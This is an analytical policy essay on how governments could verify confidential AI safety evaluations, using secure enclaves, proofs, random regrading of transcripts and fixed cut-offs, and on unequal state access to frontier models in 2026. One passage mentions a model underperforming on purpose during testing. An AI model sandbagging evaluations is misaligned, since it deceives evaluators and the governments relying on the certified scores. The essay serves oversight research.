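In a double-blind test, one party starts the enclave, and both check its signed hash against the software they expect. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and each side approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. The party that started the enclave has no special access, but it can switch the enclave off at any time. An outside state would therefore want to start the enclave itself, so that the developer couldn't stop a test that was going badly.

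Researchers have run at least three trials on different models.

| Trial | Model | Test | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | 5 rows of a public biology dataset | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds was transferring data and computing |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public tests | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) |
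| Google, AVERI, MLCommons, OpenMined and Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model | Unreleased prompts on dangerous subjects, and a separate set from Singapore | Under 5% extra computing; no total given |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that protected no real secrets. The trial did show that the human decisions would take longer than the computation. Even with everyone on one call, the participants spent almost all of the 28 minutes agreeing on what to run.

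The Cambridge trial cost 48 times as much as running the same number of tokens on an ordinary graphics chip, which cost $0.12 (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Audits*). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the extra cost of the enclave itself. The trial was also about 100 times slower. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had no graphics chip, and the researchers expect a better version to cost about five times as much as ordinary computing.

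Fitting the model into memory also required compressing it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model running on a graphics chip. The certified score is for the compressed model, so a government that took it for the full model's score would underestimate the full model.

The 2026 trial was the first to protect a real commercial model and a real secret test, in an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The secret prompts covered hazards including weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had ever processed them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. This is largely the participants' account, because most of the paper's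 authors work for Google or for OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. The figure of under 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the trial.

Singapore's part is the most relevant to outside states. Its institute tested an American company's closed model for content harmful in Singapore's own context, without giving the company the questions. A government worried about harmful content in its own language could do the same, and reuse the test on the next model.

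The trial still required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and checked the enclave's reports. The engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect that software. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, knowingly accepted this, but a state that suspected Google of hiding something would have much less reason to accept it.

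Even if those faults were fixed, a state would have to trust the chips' manufacturers, which in this trial were the American companies Intel and Nvidia. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. A false result would then stand out unless all the makers colluded, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions. A state might accept that risk for a harmless test, but a biological answer key is probably safer in one well-examined enclave than in several.

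Model size is another obstacle, because the largest models need many chips working together. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried a multi-chip system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors may learn too little about such a system from one chip's output, even if that output is trustworthy. The 2024 team also thought the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. NIST, the American standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

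### Proving a computation with mathematics

The developer could instead run the model on its own computers and produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave these answers to these questions. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. In the usual version, though, the developer has to see the test questions.

Proofs also take too much computing for a full evaluation of a large model. Schnabl and colleagues describe one proof system as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. If it were a thousand times slower, a test that takes an hour in the enclave would take about six weeks. A developer might still be able to prove a few answers that the checker picked at random.

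### What a verified score can establish

| Claim | Can these methods establish it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| This score came from this model on this test | Yes, with commitments and an enclave or proof | An automatic marker, or human markers the state trusts |
| Nobody changed the questions or cut-off afterwards | Yes, with a commitment | Publication before the test |
| The model on sale is the one tested | Yes, if the developer serves it from an enclave that checks its hash | The developer's consent |
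| The markers graded the answers correctly | Partly | A random check by a specialist |
| The test measures the danger | No | Specialists who read the questions |
| The testers tried hard enough | No | Another team that tries other techniques |
| There were no worse results elsewhere | No | A public list of tests, made before they start |

The third claim deals with part of the initialization problem. In the Cambridge design, users receive each answer with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. A health ministry could then check that its hospitals were using the model that passed the audit.

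Better hardware cannot establish the last three claims. In the invented biological test, a specialist might find that many questions would be useless to a weapon maker, but an enclave would certify the score on those questions just as reliably. It would also certify a low score if the model was underperforming on purpose or the testers gave up after an hour. A signed log could prove that the testers spent 400 hours and used certain tools, but it could not rule out that someone else would have drawn more out of the model.

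A developer can also select which result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best. A developer testing for a dangerous capability would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead. Certificates would not prevent this, because each of the 27 results could have had a valid one.

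### How many transcripts to check

In the 2026 trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. An outside state that shouldn't see dangerous answers would have to rely on someone else's grading. It could ask a cleared specialist to regrade a random sample and report only the number of grading errors.

Suppose 5% of the transcripts are graded wrongly. The chance that all *n* transcripts in a random sample are graded correctly is 0.95^*n*, so the check finds at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*. For 59 transcripts, this is about 95%. The calculation assumes a large collection. If there are only 200 transcripts, 10 of them wrongly graded, a sample of 51 is enough for a 95% chance.

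If the specialist finds no errors in 59 transcripts, the state can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. If the error rate were 1%, checking 59 transcripts would find an error only about 45% of the time, and the specialist would need to read 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The state should base the sample size on how large an error would change its decision. Shea reports that the Trilateral Initiative's experts set their sample sizes for plutonium around a diversion of about 1% of the monitored stock, because they reasoned that a country diverting that much might be making a strategic change. In the invented test, the developer had announced that a score below 45% would rule out the dangerous ability. If the model scored 68%, a 5% error rate couldn't bring the score below 45%. If it scored 43%, correcting wrong grades on 5% of the transcripts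 could raise the score to 48%, and the test would no longer rule out the ability.

The sample has to be random. The developer should commit to all the transcripts and grades before the draw. Otherwise, it could quietly correct the ones the specialist was about to read. The developer and the state can then each commit to a secret number, reveal both, and use the sum to select the transcripts. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't steer the draw.

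### Why the cut-off must be fixed beforehand

Suppose the developer keeps the score secret and agrees only to say whether it reached a cut-off. An outsider who may choose a new cut-off each time can soon work out the score. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, seven answers are enough, because each answer can roughly halve the remaining possibilities. Seven answers can distinguish 2^7, or 128, values, and there are only 101 possible scores.

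If the score is 68, the questions could go like this:

| Is the score at least… | Answer | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50? | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 76? | No | 50 to 75 |
| 63? | Yes | 63 to 75 |
| 69? | No | 63 to 68 |
| 66? | Yes | 66 to 68 |
| 67? | Yes | 67 or 68 |
| 68? | Yes | 68 |

For an overall score, the damage would be mainly commercial. But the same trick works on the score for each topic, and a full set would show an attacker where the model is most useful. The hosts in the 2009 warhead exercise similarly noticed that answers to individually harmless requests could become sensitive when combined. They suggested agreeing to requests only in principle until the inspectors had made all of them.

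The parties should therefore fix the cut-off before the test and include it in the commitment. They should also give every government the answer to the same question. If seven friendly governments could each choose a cut-off, they could coordinate their questions and work out the score as easily as one government asking seven times.

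## Whether confidential access goes mainly to a few well-resourced states

If every government gets the answer to the same question, a small state learns as much as a large one. Access to frontier models in 2026 was far less equal. Britain tested models that most other outside states could not, and even Britain lost access for a few weeks. American companies and officials decided who got access. Secrecy does not explain which states they chose, because it limits only the number of readers, which shrinks as the evidence gets more dangerous.

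Most of this record is about permission to test or use a model. A government that couldn't test a model could still have received someone else's results, so the record is only indirect evidence about who would get to read a confidential test file.

### Access and refusal in 2026

In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it feared large-scale cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company gave the model to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations that it did not name. AISI also tested it. When POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only Germany's agency said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and the agency had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with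 the company.

Anthropic's decision to hold the model back probably also weakened Europe's legal position. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had no binding claim because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. This is not quite settled, since EU guidelines count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. If Caroli is right, a company may owe foreign regulators less information about a model it considers too dangerous to sell than about a safer one that it sells.

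In June the US government took over the decision. AFP's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that on June 12 the government forced Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after finding weaknesses in their safeguards. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. ENISA, which had evidently obtained some access since April, lost it. Some early testers of the older preview kept theirs, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. Constantin (2026) writes in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that keeping access depended on the export rule, not merit.

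Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. The dispute had started over weak safeguards. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access to new models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No outside state appears to have gained similar access.

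On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting AISI test it, which it had never done with an earlier model. The company said that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to admit others, including foreign ones. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

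A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's first reason as "Because they're American companies". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials may have reviewed Astra first. It is also unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 at officials' request or by its own choice.

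The Telegraph reported on October 11, less than three weeks after the request became public, that the administration had dropped it, though the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

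By December there was better evidence than a minister's word that access had resumed at OpenAI. The company said that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Help Net Security notes that the model's safeguards were off during the test, which AISI could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's cooperation. This doesn't show that Anthropic has also resumed access.

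### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In November the United States and China, the two main developer states, discussed sharing evidence with each other. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the channel in September. That month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng also discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI. The emergency mechanism was still not operating then, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

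Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

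BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish these guardrails but does not explain what they are. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's summary, as these outlets report them, mentions test methods. The plan to share test methods may be continuing in private, but it has no known result so far.

Alongside the talks, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so the subject is probably still open.

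Even a successful private exchange between Washington and Beijing would do little for an outside state. If the two governments agreed on how to run a biological test, each could judge the other's results better, but other states would benefit only if the two published the method or gave it to other testers. Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. That objection is reasonable, but it would also apply to a test method that only two governments had, which would exclude the other 191 members of the United Nations.

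### Why some states got access and others did not

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the pattern in April. By June about 200 organisations, including the US government, had Mythos Preview, which is slightly more than the number of states in the world. Anthropic was evidently willing to trust many outsiders with a model it considered dangerous, and most European cyber agencies were still not among them, as far as is known. (Using a model with some protections in place is less sensitive than reading a biological answer key, so Anthropic might have been much stricter with the latter.)

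The developer's location seems to matter most. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April but could not test Mythos 5.1 in September, although it had lost neither staff nor funding. The American company and the American government had changed their minds. ENISA's competence likewise did not change on June 12.

Testing budgets matter less than one might expect, since CAISSI had first claim on American models with far less money than AISI. Associated Press (2026) reports that CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) gives $15 million for CAISSI and nearly $90 million for AISI, or about a sixth. Neither source explains why the figures differ, but they might cover different years or funds.

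Lee and Hedlin also cite a count of 59 notable American models last year and one British model. If CAISI had to test all 59, it would have only about $170,000 to $250,000 for each. A state can have the legal power to obtain evidence but lack the means to examine it. China has a similar problem. Its government has broad authority over Chinese companies but no central testing body like CAISI, and many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access.

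Expertise probably mattered in April, when a company was choosing whom to admit. The Decoder argues that Europe lacked a counterpart with AISI's technical skill. AISI had over 100 technical staff, had tested at least 16 models and could pay above standard government rates. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in the autumn of 2025 it had unfilled leadership posts and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs. These differences could plausibly explain why a company would rather work with AISI than with the AI Office. However, AISI had also been building relationships with the companies since 2023, and the effect of that head start is hard to separate from the effect of its expertise.

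Alliances help states get access, but Britain's alliance with the US did not guarantee it. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, Britain was due to announce a partnership with the US defence department on military AI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The two governments could evidently deepen military cooperation while the US kept models from British testers. The alliance may have made the September request easier to reverse, since Narayan credited close work with the Americans, and a country without such ties would have had fewer people to contact.

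Alliance ties also influence who hears from AISI. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as partners for joint work on AI security, although she said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Britain has since made agreements with Canada and Australia. When it announced the Australian agreement, the British science and technology department, DSIT, said AISI shares best practice with research bodies "across the world's major economies", a group that excludes most countries.

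The 2026 record provides little evidence of how much secure facilities matter. They don't explain why Britain lost access in September, since the official reason for that month's request was the security of American systems, and nobody publicly blamed weak protection at AISI. Facilities would matter more once a developer state agreed to share a classified file, because a government without a guarded reading room or cleared staff could not handle it securely.

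### The case for a small circle of readers

Limiting who reads the most dangerous items makes sense because a leak can't be undone. A company may also share more if it knows every reader. The IAEA followed this reasoning when it let only nationals of nuclear-weapon states read weapon designs.

The formula for governments that hold a secret document also works for individual readers. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the evidence in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 10 readers and 18% with 40. If each of 193 states sent two readers, the chance with all 386 would be about 86%. Even strong supporters of equal access should hesitate to give a biological answer key to that many people.

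The 0.5% is an assumption, and in practice the readers' risks of leaking would be neither equal nor independent. Suppose 376 of the 386 readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, but the other ten, targeted by a foreign intelligence service, each have a 10% chance. The chance of a leak is then about 76%. Removing those ten would shrink the group by less than 3% but cut the chance of a leak to about 31%. Choosing readers carefully may therefore reduce the risk more than admitting fewer of them. A government's wealth does not reliably indicate which readers are most likely to leak. The Douma documents leaked from inside the chemical weapons body, even though it had detailed secrecy rules and vetted staff.

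Readers can also share a weakness. If they all use the same reading room and it has a hidden camera, forty readers add little more risk than ten. But a well-run room that prevents readers from taking notes out could lower the risk from each of them. Forty readers with a 0.1% chance each would give about a 4% chance of a leak, compared with about 5% for ten readers at 0.5% each.

The foreign readers would also add to an existing risk of leaks, because under Anthropic's rules at least 200 of its employees receive each unredacted Risk Report. If each employee had the same 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would already be about 63% a year. Forty foreign readers would raise that by 7 percentage points, to 70%, compared with an increase of 18 points if nobody else had read the report. Far fewer employees would see a biological answer key, so foreign readers would add relatively more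 risk there.

Not everyone needs to read the same items, and this changes the trade-off more than anything else. Suppose that a leak of the answer keys would do 1,000 units of harm and a leak of the summary scores would do 1. Using the original 0.5%, the expected harm in a year would be:

| Who reads what | Chance the keys leak | Chance the scores leak | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people read both | 5% | 5% | 49 |
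| 386 people read both | 86% | 86% | 856 |
| 10 people read both; 376 read only the scores | 5% | 86% | 50 |

Letting two people from every state read the scores would raise the expected harm by less than 2%. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is invented, but at 100 to 1 the increase would still be only about 16%. The argument for a small circle is therefore strong for the answer keys but weak for the scores, the testers' effort and most safeguard results. It does not support a developer state's restricting the whole file because the keys are dangerous.

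### Remedies for unequal access

Neighbouring states could share a team of experts to read the confidential evidence. If fifteen countries paid for four specialists at $250,000 each a year, including training and travel, each country would pay about $67,000 a year. Even on the lower figure, CAISSI costs about 150 times that. Ten such teams would represent 150 states with only 40 readers. Britain coordinates the international network of testing institutes, according to DSIT, and the network could help train the teams. But it would be a poor substitute for them, because it grew out of an agreement among just ten countries and the EU, which the UK government announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

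The developer state could block a pool by refusing to let a shared specialist report to fifteen governments. Under originator control, a Kenyan specialist who read a classified file could not brief Uganda without the developer state's permission. The access agreement would therefore have to name every member as a recipient from the start. The pool could also fail because neighbours who distrust each other may not agree on whom to send.

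States could take turns sending someone to read the confidential evidence. This would cost little money and keep the number of readers small at any one time. But with ten seats, two-year terms and 190 states, each state would get a turn only once every 38 years, which is too slow for a country worried about a model released this spring.

Rotation also limits leaks less than it seems to, because people remember what they have read after their terms end. After ten years, fifty people would know something about the files. Each group would also leave just as it was learning to spot a bad test. Rotating seats would suit a board that approves testing methods better than a team that reads answer keys. A developer state could still stall either body when a rival's turn came.

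An international fund could pay for a guarded reading site, translators and travel, so that a state wouldn't need its own secure facility. If 100 states each sent two people once a year at $10,000 a person, travel would cost $2 million a year. The building and its guards would probably cost more. Embassy reading rooms, like those used in the Airbus dispute, would be cheaper but would put the confidential file in many more places.

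Money alone would not secure access. The developer state could refuse visas if the site were on its territory, or refuse to send the file if the site were somewhere neutral. The fund would help most after the developer state had agreed to admit foreign readers, because which readers came would then no longer depend on their governments' budgets.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention see one another's declarations regardless of wealth or friendship. If a treaty gave states a similar right to AI evidence, they would not have to seek access as a favour, as Narayan did in October. But the states with the most to disclose would have to agree. The current US administration would probably refuse, since Trump has said that the United States opposes any globalist regulation of AI.

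The developer state would also need to have the evidence it promised to share. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but it isn't a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin argue that enforceable measures would have to follow. Without a domestic duty to report, the US government could comply fully with a treaty but have very little evidence to share.

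The right should apply when a model reaches a capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Otherwise the difficulty Caroli described would return, and governments would have the weakest claim to evidence about models too dangerous to release. The treaty would also need to pay for experts, because a ministry without a virologist would gain little from the right to read a virology test.

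The developer state could promise to send every government a short unclassified summary on the day that any foreign government learns of a threshold result. The summary could follow the short form suggested for declarations under a treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and also report any disagreement among the testers and how well the safeguards worked. Preparing it would mainly take a few days of staff time, plus a check that it contained nothing hazardous. Readers would not need a clearance, and a leak would do almost no harm.

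A company or developer state could quietly block this remedy by making the summary too vague to use. To guard against that, an independent tester or a cleared representative who had read the full file could certify that the summary was fair. A state receiving it still couldn't check whether the testers had asked the right questions, but it could warn its hospitals, and it would hear the news at the same time as richer governments. Sharing such a summary would help most states more than a rare chance to read the answer keys, and it is also the easiest remedy to introduce without a treaty.

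### Which states the Manchester Compact would leave out

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders are to meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28 that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact is still only a proposal (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

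10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails. Two are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The other two, which bear more directly on access, are that governments and the public should learn about the risks, with developers reporting incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.

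The summary of the guardrails doesn't say which governments would learn about the risks, how much they would learn or who would choose the experts. At the United Nations in September, Burnham promised standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. "We" could mean every country, the G20 or mainly Britain, which had just lost its early access to an Anthropic model.

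The choice of the G20 suggests one of the narrower meanings. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a POLITICO analysis, says that Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards, as Gordon Brown did for financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The two unions represent another 77 United Nations members, but the other 97 would have no seat, even indirectly.

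Those 97 include Singapore, whose institute has tested a closed American model in a secure enclave, and Norway, which helped design an information barrier for nuclear inspections. The compact would therefore leave out some of the countries best able to help design it. It would also leave out Bangladesh, Pakistan, the Philippines, Ukraine and most small island states, where a serious cyberattack or an outbreak could do at least as much damage as in Britain. Britain can invite guests to the summit, but they would have no continuing right to evidence.

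The 77 states in the two unions may not be much better off. An African Union official could attend a confidential briefing but be unable to pass anything on to Ghana or Rwanda. If the compact provides for such briefings, it should specify whether they are for the union's officials or for its member governments.

Britain's choice of a small group is understandable, because the G20 includes both main developer states and nearly all the others with serious AI companies. An agreement among 193 governments would take longer, and Burnham already accepts that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act (Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). But a small group works only if its essential members agree, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Either could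 block the text, because the G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami. These could make access less unequal without any change in membership by requiring developers to send the same unclassified summary to every government, including the 97 with no seat. If the United States or China rejected that requirement, Britain could still start by sending the harmless findings from AISI's own tests to all states on the day it briefs its own ministers. It would need the companies' agreement for unreleased models, but could probably begin at once with models already on sale.
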